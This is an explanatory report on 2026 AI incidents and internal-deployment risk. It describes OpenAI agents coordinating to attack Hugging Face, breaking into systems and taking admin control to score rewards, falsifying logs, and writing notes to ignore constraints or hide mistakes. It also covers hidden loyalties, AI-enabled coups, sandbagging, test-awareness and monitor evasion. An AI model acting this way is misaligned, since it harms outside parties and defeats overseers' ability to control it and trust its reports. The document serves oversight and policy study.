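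METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning of one agent, who called the attack "arguably unauthorized" before adding, "Yet goal solution." Some agents also took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others.

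Impossible problems made this more likely, because an agent with a task it can't solve, a very large budget and no way to give up will keep looking for another way to score. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to find the board and use it.

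OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high score. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that offered no way to do so. It took administrator control of its machine, changed the time, and earned a reward. Probing of this sort and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some of the model's training took place while the first message board and the route to the internet were open, so it had a chance to practise.

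This is an example of how a fault in training can reach the finished model without anyone intending it. OpenAI concluded only that the rewards "may have contributed" to what the model did later. The rising rates fit that explanation, but they come from OpenAI's own review of its records, and the METR and Redwood review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### What the outside reviewers examined

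OpenAI invited METR and Redwood in while it was still conducting its own investigation. The three reviewers spent six days at its offices over three visits. They had planned only two, but OpenAI asked them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, with the agents' reasoning intact, and spoke at some length with nine researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000.

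OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, but almost everything the reviewers read dated from July 7 to July 13. The reviewers answered seven agreed questions about which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why. The parties agreed not to cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, or how good OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were. The review also excluded the May training incidents and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

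The review therefore provides good evidence about the agents but almost none about the company. No independent reviewer has published an account of what happened to the observation in late May, or why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue on June 27, so the public has only OpenAI's account. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, and a safety committee of its foundation's board oversaw the work, but neither the advisers nor the committee has published a separate assessment.

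The reviewers could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and general terms of the engagement. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets and removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. METR also admits it worried that a critical review might discourage companies from inviting future reviews. It says this affected some judgment calls during drafting, but it stands by its findings.

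The three reviewers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious. The reviewers saw no lies in the analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

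The transcripts were not fully reliable, because in at least 96 of them an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI keeps another set of logs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

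Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also reported that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents or answer Fortune's questions about it. OpenAI's 37-page report contained no code and much less technical evidence than Hugging Face's account of July 29. However, OpenAI's summary post quotes some of the agents' messages, and METR says the instructions made clear that agents could use only the specified flaw. METR's description makes a careless prompt a less likely explanation, but outsiders still cannot read the exact wording.

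### The disclosures of September 2026

The August reports did not cover everything OpenAI knew. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's agents had used a long-dormant German software wiki as another message board. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), they found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Its statement followed a Reuters report on the wiki, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

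On September 16 OpenAI published six more incidents and a procedure for reporting others. It conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Two of the incidents involved models that wrote notes to themselves during training. OpenAI found 27 notes in which an unreleased model from the Astra family instructed itself to disregard its normal constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes instructing itself to conceal mistakes. When another model could not find earnings figures for a California county, it tried exposed credentials without permission and then made the figures up. In the remaining cases, agents swapped answers through OpenAI's package server or put files on public websites without permission. The earliest case dated from October 2025, eleven months before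 OpenAI disclosed it.

Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer. An incident like the one at Hugging Face would be a complex case, although OpenAI says it may issue a first notice before an investigation ends. The procedure is voluntary. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not have covered these events.

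OpenAI, outside researchers and the press revealed more later in the month. Agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website, and tried to hack other websites, including some US government ones. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said the total could grow well beyond that, and that many cases were not yet public.

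This number is easy to misread because it combines real-world episodes with episodes from stress tests, in which a company deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. It also includes failed attempts, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, but Anthropic had designed those tasks so that escape was the only way to solve them. A company that made 200,000 runs of that kind would record 3,000 attempted escapes without any real-world event. The total shows how much material the companies have to sort through, but it is a poor guide to how often a model does something dangerous in ordinary use. A more useful figure would count only unprompted episodes that affected systems outside the test, and neither company has published one.

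### Was it a one-off?

According to Mills, some people at OpenAI point out that the test was unusual and involved an unreleased model, and they expect better controls to make later incidents less severe. In its technical report, OpenAI likewise blamed a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the research model's main partner in the attack, runs with many more safeguards when customers use it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late September that the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe incident the company had seen.

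Fried and Sabin disagree, arguing that it was increasingly clear the attack was not an isolated case. Later disclosures support them on the behaviour. Agents working on quite different tasks set up message boards, used credentials they had no right to, and moved files through public websites. In August OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had also seen its models go beyond the limits of their tests. METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. The Hugging Face attack remains unusual in the scale of its coordination and damage.

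Many security experts say that basic controls would have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the cause was both inadequate controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, although OpenAI made the estimate after improving its monitors with this incident in mind. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert, two weeks before the break-in.

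## How could an insider misuse an unreleased model?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. A person with access to the same models could order an attack and choose the target more carefully. Security specialists call this an insider threat, meaning the danger that an employee or contractor with legitimate access misuses, steals or alters a model. The people who run an AI company are also insiders, and they can do things that no employee could.

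### What the model adds

An employee who wants to hurt people outside the company would gain most from a helpful-only model. An attacker's skill usually limits the damage they can do. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist, already an expert, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. A helpful-only model might give some of that expertise to someone who lacked it. How much the model adds depends on what the employee could get elsewhere. If a freely downloadable model with its safeguards removed is nearly as good, the employee gains little by misusing the one at work.

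An insider could also give outsiders access to the model itself. Sharing a login is less serious, because the company can cancel it and may have a record of its use. If an insider copies the weights, the company cannot get them back, and whoever receives them can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Stolen weights are also useful sooner than most trade secrets. A rival that steals a chip design, for example, still has to manufacture the chips.

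Somebody with access to training could alter a model so that it secretly serves them. A model with this hidden loyalty would appear to serve its users but favour one person or group when it had the chance, and it could judge when to do so. A back door in ordinary software performs a fixed function in one program, but a hidden loyalty might operate in every part of the company that used the model, including the part that trains the next one.

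Executives can misuse an unreleased model without stealing it. They usually need staff to carry out an improper plan, and staff can refuse, resign or talk to a reporter. A model that can hack a competitor or plan a covert political campaign reduces the number of people they have to tell.

### The cases on record

There is no publicly confirmed case of an employee using a helpful-only model to cause harm, copying a frontier model's weights, or training a hidden loyalty into one. The known incidents of 2025 and 2026 are milder, and only some involve unreleased models.

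The clearest example involves Mythos Preview. On the day Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, members of a private online group began using it without permission, and they still had access two weeks later. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they guessed the model's location from Anthropic's past practices, which they knew about because hackers had earlier stolen information from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

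Bloomberg broke the story, citing an unnamed person who provided screenshots and a live demonstration. The person said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the roughly 40 partner companies probably had legitimate access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also inferred that China must already have the model, but one contractor's carelessness is weak evidence for that.

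An employee of Elon Musk's company xAI accidentally published a private access key on the code-sharing site GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private models, including unreleased and development versions of the chatbot Grok and others that appeared to be trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a firm that scans for exposed keys, warned the employee on March 2, 2025, but the key still worked on April 30, when the firm contacted xAI's security team (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). KrebsOnSecurity reported no misuse, though anyone who found the key could have queried the models during those two months.

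Two better-known incidents at xAI involved the public version of Grok. According to Newsday, Grok had instructions in February 2025 to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, and xAI blamed an employee. The Decoder reports that xAI described this person as a former OpenAI employee. Early on May 14, someone changed Grok's system prompt to require a particular response on a political topic, and the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement published by VentureBeat, xAI said the change had bypassed its code review. The company promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts. It did not name the person responsible.

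The Grok incidents are the nearest thing on record to an insider altering a model for their own ends. They involved a changed prompt, which is much easier to find and reverse than changed weights, and users noticed the change within a day because Grok was posting its answers on a social network. An internal model has no such audience, so a subtler change, such as a slight preference for one team's proposals, could last far longer.

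Outsiders exposed most of these incidents. A reporter's source revealed the Mythos incident, security researchers found the xAI key, and puzzled users noticed the May change to Grok. A company that catches an employee misusing an internal model has little reason to announce it, so the number of public cases is a very poor guide to the total.

### What a company could report

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report insider risk to regulators under the headings of means, motive and opportunity. An insider needs all three to misuse a model, so good evidence that any one is missing suggests that the risk is lower.

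| | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Means | How much the internal model helps with biological, chemical or cyber weapons compared with public models; scores on tests of dangerous capabilities; whether the model refuses clearly harmful requests from authorized staff |
| Motive | Background checks for high-risk jobs; violations of security rules, whether or not anyone meant harm; how the company identifies worrying behaviour, and how many people it flagged |
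| Opportunity | Who may query, fine-tune or copy the models, with the number of people at each tier; how many can use versions with reduced safety filters; whether the company logs all use and looks for unusual patterns; approval rules; security tests and past breaches |

The number of people at each tier may be the most useful of these, because it is easy to collect and hard to misrepresent. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one person in 10,000 would misuse a model in a given year. If 100 people have access, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. If 3,000 have access, it is about 26%. Vetting lowers the risk per person, but a company can often reduce the number of people with access much faster.

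Figures on motive are harder to interpret, because a company that flagged only two employees in a quarter may have trustworthy staff or poor detection. The armed forces screen staff who handle nuclear weapons for reliability throughout their service, but even they cannot see what someone intends. Delaney and colleagues accept that the best personnel security would miss some people, especially foreign agents. Recording violations that caused no harm is a sensible way around this problem, since it measures conduct. The case of the xAI employee whose key stayed active for two months would count, whatever the employee intended.

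Delaney and colleagues want nearly all of this to go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a description of the defences would help someone plan around them. That reasoning is right for monitoring methods and vetting criteria, but less convincing for totals, such as the number of people who can use a helpful-only model. Knowing whether that number is 40 or 400 would help a thief very little, and the public would learn a good deal from it.

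In its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic said that its security standard was not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on internal models, places the leading companies at roughly the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. A system at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders but not a capable state. The two assessments are consistent if the insiders it can stop are people acting alone, since an employee working with a foreign intelligence service has that service's tools and money as well as staff access.

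### Safeguards and their cost

The usual remedy is to give people only the access their work requires. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers based on need and possibly on security clearance. Most staff might query the standard model, a smaller group could use the helpful-only version, and very few could access the weights. These limits hamper research because safety researchers are often the people with good reasons to use dangerous versions. They test with helpful-only models, and they train "model organisms", which are models made to misbehave on purpose, to find out whether monitoring catches them. A researcher who waits a week for permission may test a version that the company has already replaced.

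*Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests putting the stricter controls first on internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public model. This would limit the disruption and let the company try the controls on a small scale. The company would first need a complete list of its internal models, including minor variants that nobody has tested. The essay also recommends asking staff which controls they could accept, since a scheme that ignores the burden on them will probably fail.

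Two-person approval prevents anyone from carrying out a sensitive action alone. It suits rare and obvious actions, such as copying weights or switching off a filter. If agents start experiments all day, requiring a second signature on each would halt research. The rule also works only if software enforces it. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, and somebody got around it. Approval adds little protection when the approver cannot understand what they are approving. The rule is weakest against hidden loyalties, because the second person would have to spot a few harmful examples among perhaps millions in a training set.

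Logs help catch misuse that the other controls miss, provided the culprit can't edit them. An administrator can often delete the record of their own actions. To prevent this, a company can immediately send every entry to a separate system run by people who have no access to the models. Each entry can also include a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing an old record creates a detectable mismatch. These measures would also help against AI agents, some of which falsified records of their own work at OpenAI. But complete logs take a lot of time to read and make employees feel watched, and those from a helpful-only model may contain the instructions the company is trying to protect.

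Tighter control can also discourage legitimate safety work. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The accusation was about information, not misuse of a model. OpenAI called the alleged mishandling a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

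In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the working norms of the time and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. A company has to be able to punish people who mishandle secrets, but the same rules govern what its staff can tell outside assessors. If those rules are unclear, cautious employees will say less than the company would have allowed. Clear written rules on what they may share would weaken security very little.

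### Could executives use a model to seize power?

All these safeguards depend on the people in charge wanting them to work. An executive may be able to grant an exception, replace the security team or order a training run whose purpose few people know.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the most extreme form of this risk, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. They argue that anyone who seizes power illegally has always needed help. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep the state running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that matched top human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design could do much of this work, and a small group could then seize power without their help.

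The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that openly obey one person. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and that loyalty might spread as the model helped build its successors and governments bought them. Or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade while everyone else had weaker ones. These routes can combine, since a group with exclusive access would find it easier to hide a loyalty.

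The historical premise is sound but incomplete, because replacing officials is easier than replacing soldiers. AI companies have no armies, so their executives would need a government to put their models in charge of weapons or police work. The government could test the models first, buy from several suppliers and keep people in the chain of command. The argument is more persuasive about heads of state, who already command armed forces, than about technology executives. The main way for executives to get around this obstacle is to build a hidden loyalty into their models, so independent testing by military buyers is unusually important.

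A plotter also probably could not rely on the model's loyalty. OpenAI could not get its agents to stay within the limits of a test, and a plotter would want something harder, a model that keeps a secret for years, through retraining, and then acts correctly in a situation nobody could rehearse. Developers train "model organisms" with hidden aims for research, so such a model can be made, but it is much less certain that the aim would survive several generations of further training. A failed plot could still be a disaster. Someone who used AI to avoid depending on other people would have few people left to help control it, and a model with goals of its own might keep the power it was supposed to hand over.

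Exclusive access depends on a lead over everyone else. Anthropic's six-week head start with Mythos Preview was a real advantage but far from enough to overpower a state, and OpenAI also has strong unreleased models. Davidson and colleagues would reply that automated research could lengthen such a lead. Stix and colleagues also describe a slower scenario, in which a company builds up power unnoticed and democratic institutions gradually weaken. This may be the more realistic danger because it needs no army or single decisive moment, and it is harder to distinguish from ordinary commercial success.

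For now, the best protection against either version may be that many employees would have to know about it. More than two dozen people told Axios about internal arguments at Anthropic and OpenAI, and an attempt to take over a government would presumably trouble more employees than those arguments did. But this protection weakens as AI agents take over the work, because fewer employees will be close enough to a project to notice its purpose.

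## Why does testing before release miss the risks of internal use?

Companies run many of their safety tests to decide whether a model is fit to release. These tests help protect customers, but staff and agents may have been using the model for weeks by the time the tests finish. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* is the best-known statement of the problem, and later work on internal deployment cites it.

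METR contrasted AI models, which can do harm before their release, with ordinary products. A manufacturer can leave a crash test or a check for choking hazards until just before sale, because a car or a toy in a warehouse doesn't hurt anyone. But somebody can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. An employee with access can misuse the model, and agents running on it can sabotage research or try to copy the weights to outside machines. The model may also have written code and training data for its successor. A bad test result can still stop the release, but it can't undo any of this. METR noted that somebody could still steal the weights even if the company stopped using the model.

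METR thought testing before release was probably necessary. It also asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to monitor their own use. It admitted that its past work had focused on release.

Practice has partly changed since then. Google DeepMind extended its safety framework in September 2025 to cover safeguards for large-scale internal use. Anthropic has held a review before giving staff wide access to a model, and METR has started to assess whole companies as well as single releases. But tests can still miss the risks of internal use in four ways.

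### No release, so no test

If a safety framework requires tests before release, a model that the company never plans to release may not get them. For example, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, says that Meta's framework commits it to reporting on its tests for each frontier release. Delaney and colleagues point out that a model kept inside the company also misses the audits, public scrutiny and attacks by outside testers that come with a launch. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was in this position.

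Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a full system card despite deciding against general release. But Anthropic was still giving the model to partners, who needed to know about it, whereas an internal-only model has no outside users to inform. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. The question specifically included models that the company would not release.

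### Tests that finish after staff have started

The Future of Life Institute's survey for its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) asked companies whether outside safety tests came before or after "broad internal deployment", which it defined as many teams having access for normal use. Five companies returned the survey, and three answered this question. OpenAI said that outside testers had finished after broad internal use began. One company answered "before". Another answered "partial", meaning that hacking, scheming and awareness of being in a test were the only areas where all the outside tests had come first.

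OpenAI gave the same answer in July 2025 and July 2026. A company gains nothing by admitting this, so the answer is probably reliable. Outsiders may still have tested the models earlier, since OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. The answer "before" is harder to interpret, because a company could give it after a brief, narrow test.

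Like the tests, the survey misses internal use, because its question about timing covers only each company's most capable public model. A company could truthfully answer "before" while its staff used a stronger model that no outsider had tested.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (July 2025), companies also described their own requirements for broad internal use of a model. xAI said it had no formal requirements, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI said its requirements were less strict than those for release. OpenAI said it would need extra safeguards during development for models at its "Critical" level of capability, and that it had no such models. A year later, OpenAI instead told the institute that strong hacking skills made internal use a risk in itself, because a model inclined to copy itself out or sabotage research could plausibly succeed. OpenAI's agents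 attacked Hugging Face in the same month that the institute published that answer.

Governments can also learn of a model only after its developer has started using it internally. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim quotes Dave Kasten as saying that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it.

### Testing one version and using another

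Most of the results in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview come from the final snapshot, but staff had spent much of the previous six weeks using earlier snapshots. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, and nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved earlier snapshots. Anthropic described these incidents in the card, but someone who read only the final test scores would have too favourable a picture of the model that staff had been using.

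Even at release, a model often differs slightly from the version the company tested. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) that it had tested an earlier version of its model and then repeated the automated tests on the final one. Google DeepMind made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing. Such differences may not matter much, but an internal model can also have fewer filters, more tools and wider permissions than the tested version.

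Outside testers can examine some of the risks of internal use. OpenAI, for example, gave some testers a helpful-only version of GPT-5.5. But testers who connect to a model from outside the company cannot see how it behaves with the company's codebase and computing cluster. Kwon and Casper add that AI systems working together can behave in ways that none of them does alone, as OpenAI's agents did once they had a message board.

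### Changes after the test

Customers dislike products that change without warning, so a developer usually updates a public model in distinct versions. Kwon and Casper argue that internal systems face no such pressure. A company can keep training them on its own data and connecting them to other systems, with no obvious point at which to test again. Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview several times after staff began using it. Those changes made the model safer, but other changes could have made it less safe, and the review before first use would not have covered them.

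If a company tests a model while it can only read code and later lets it start training runs, the old test result no longer describes the risk, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

### What a one-day review can detect

Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is the best-documented attempt to test a model before wide internal use. The company's testers ran automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and gave it a week's worth of requests that staff had made to coding agents. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

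The model refused to help with either theft, even under pressure. Anthropic found no sign of consistent, unwanted goals and allowed internal use. But the testers also found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes invented steps it had not carried out.

But the review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring. Early versions took reckless shortcuts, forced their way past technical obstacles and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky they were when it first allowed internal use. It explains that its automated tester had trouble imitating very long working sessions, a small test group could not try the variety of tasks that the whole staff would, and a 24-hour limit led people to focus on the most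 blatant dangers.

Rare behaviour is also hard to find in a small sample. In Anthropic's monitoring, attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. If the rate were one in 10,000 and the test resembled ordinary use, testers who read 1,000 responses would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case. They would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Clearly dishonest acts, such as planting a security flaw and then reporting it as a discovery, appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of responses. At that rate, testers would need to read about 1.5 million responses for the same 95% chance.

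Testers can improve their odds of catching misbehavior by choosing the right situations. Anthropic found that attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked the access it needed or when a fault blocked its work. OpenAI's agents also misbehaved most when they faced problems they could not solve. A test made up of blocked tasks might therefore reveal in hours behavior that would take weeks to appear in ordinary use. But testers have to guess which situations matter, and monitoring during use will still catch behavior they did not anticipate.

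### When a model recognizes a test

More test runs would not solve the problem if the model behaves differently in tests, because good results would reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere. A model that recognizes a safety test might behave better than it would at work. On a test of dangerous skills, it might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Neither would require an elaborate plan. If training mostly rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests, the model might have learned to behave well in those situations.

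Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity, as well as its written reasoning, for signs that it suspected it was being tested. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, it found evidence that the model was privately considering this possibility. That doesn't mean the model acted on it, and Anthropic thought the rate was low enough, together with its other evidence, for it to understand the model reasonably fully. During the 24-hour review, staff also ran some tests with this awareness artificially suppressed. If a model behaves worse under suppression, its ordinary test results probably made it look better behaved than it is.

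This problem matters more for internal use because real work inside a company is hard to imitate. It involves a huge codebase, colleagues with histories, and tasks that last for days. An artificial version may contain enough mistakes to be recognizable as fake.

### The cost of testing before every use

Developers can fairly object that they could not test every version before anyone used it. OpenAI gave outside testers at most a little over two weeks with GPT-5.5 before release. If a company produced a usable snapshot every week, staff would already be using a newer version by the time a test of that length ended. Outside testers are also in short supply. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had chosen not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because METR lacked the capacity.

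Testing can also be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Somebody has to run a model, often with its safeguards off, to find out what it can do, so no company can finish testing a model before anyone uses it. In practice, a rule requiring testing before internal use would have to require that a small group use the model under tight containment before everyone else does.

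These are good objections to a full outside evaluation of every snapshot, but they are much weaker against a short internal review of an unusually capable model. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview delayed wide internal use by only a day.

### When should a test be due?

Only a test before first internal use can prevent harm from that use, and at that point the company can still easily decide against using the model. But the test covers only one version and is usually rushed.

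Tests at fixed intervals would cover later changes, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has missed a date. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. But its February 2026 report covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, and staff began using Mythos Preview that month. The schedule alone would have made the next report due between May and August, but Anthropic published an update in April because its policy also requires one when it releases a significantly more capable model. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete. If that length keeps doubling about every four months, it will grow by about 70% between reports that are three months apart and nearly triple between those six months apart.

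A measured jump in capability could trigger a test, whatever the date. Delaney and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which a company would write a new risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Mythos Preview supports the idea. Every version looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of its inclinations alone, and Anthropic attributes the added risk to the model's greater ability and the new uses this allowed. The trigger would be less reliable for a model like OpenAI's research prototype, which was dangerous partly because it was so persistent. It would also miss a change in permissions, and a model that hid its abilities might never set it off.

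The most practical approach is probably to run quick automated tests on every snapshot and require a longer review when scores jump or when the company gives a model significant new access. Reviews on fixed dates would catch gradual changes that never amount to a jump. The company should decide what counts as a jump before it trains the model, because once staff rely on a new model, they have a reason to conclude that it isn't very different from the last one.

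## What do companies require of themselves before they use a model internally?

A company can use its safety framework to set out in advance when a new model needs a longer review. Twelve developers had published frameworks by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies began writing them voluntarily, but some laws now require the largest developers to publish and follow one. The frameworks differ widely in what they require of a company before its own staff use a model.

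### Five frameworks compared

The Anthropic entry below is based on version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. The other entries are based on the frameworks that METR compiled in December 2025 and on what the companies have told the Future of Life Institute. Some of those companies may have changed their rules since.

| Company | What brings an internal model under the rules | What follows | What the public sees |
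|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risks from misalignment or automated research well above those it has already analysed in public | A risk analysis, including the safeguards in place | A risk report every three to six months, and sometimes an extra analysis within 30 days |
| OpenAI | A "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability | Security controls at "High"; full safeguards at "Critical", even with no release planned | A system card at release; incident reports since September 2026 |
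| Google DeepMind | Large-scale internal use of a model at a "critical capability level" | Safeguards suited to that level | Reports on released models |
| Meta | A "critical" level of risk | A halt to development if Meta cannot reduce the risk | Test results for each frontier release |
| xAI | No formal requirement for internal use in 2025 | Procedures that xAI "may utilize" | Reports on released models |

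OpenAI requires robust safeguards before it releases a model at the "High" level, but only security controls while the model is in development. Staff can therefore use a model just short of the next level, "Critical", without most of the protections OpenAI would require before releasing it. METR found a condition for halting development in every framework in the table except xAI's.

Management makes the decisions in all five companies, and no outsider can veto internal use. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust must approve a risk report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models posing similar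 risks anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the company's account of how each kind of severe harm could happen.

Because all five frameworks provide for revisions, a company can usually change a rule rather than waive it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

### When an internal model counts at Anthropic

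Anthropic's rule on internal models mainly requires the company to report on their risks. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its regular risk reports must also cover such models, including any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research.

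The 30 days run from the determination, not from the day staff start using the model. The policy sets no deadline for the determination, and staff can use the model in the meantime. The rule also does not cover some insider threats. If an internal model were unusually good at designing biological weapons but no riskier in other ways, Anthropic would not have to report on it unless it released the model.

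Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) made a stronger commitment, to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic split the policy into plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that can automate AI research if the company clearly leads its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained.

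Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate research, a developer should probably have internal controls against executives misusing a model, which even its chief executive cannot easily get around. This is a recommendation, and Anthropic has not committed to building such controls.

### How Anthropic argues that internal use is acceptable

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, argues at length that the company's use of its own models is safe enough. It covers the company's models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and an internal-only model called Model 2. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

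Model 2 is only slightly better than Mythos 5 overall, but the difference is larger on research. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic described Model 2 in a scheduled report, whereas outsiders learned of OpenAI's internal-only model because of a break-in.

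Anthropic considers three sources of catastrophe: misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In the section on misalignment, which is the most relevant to internal use, Anthropic describes eight paths by which a model could cause a disaster and argues that each is unlikely to lead to one.

| Path | Why Anthropic thinks disaster is unlikely |
|---|---|
| Doing deliberately weak work on safety research | This alone would probably not be catastrophic, and staff might well notice |
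| Sabotaging particular safety research, planting back doors in code, or poisoning a later model's training data | The model would have to try repeatedly, and staff would probably catch an attempt in time to undo the harm |
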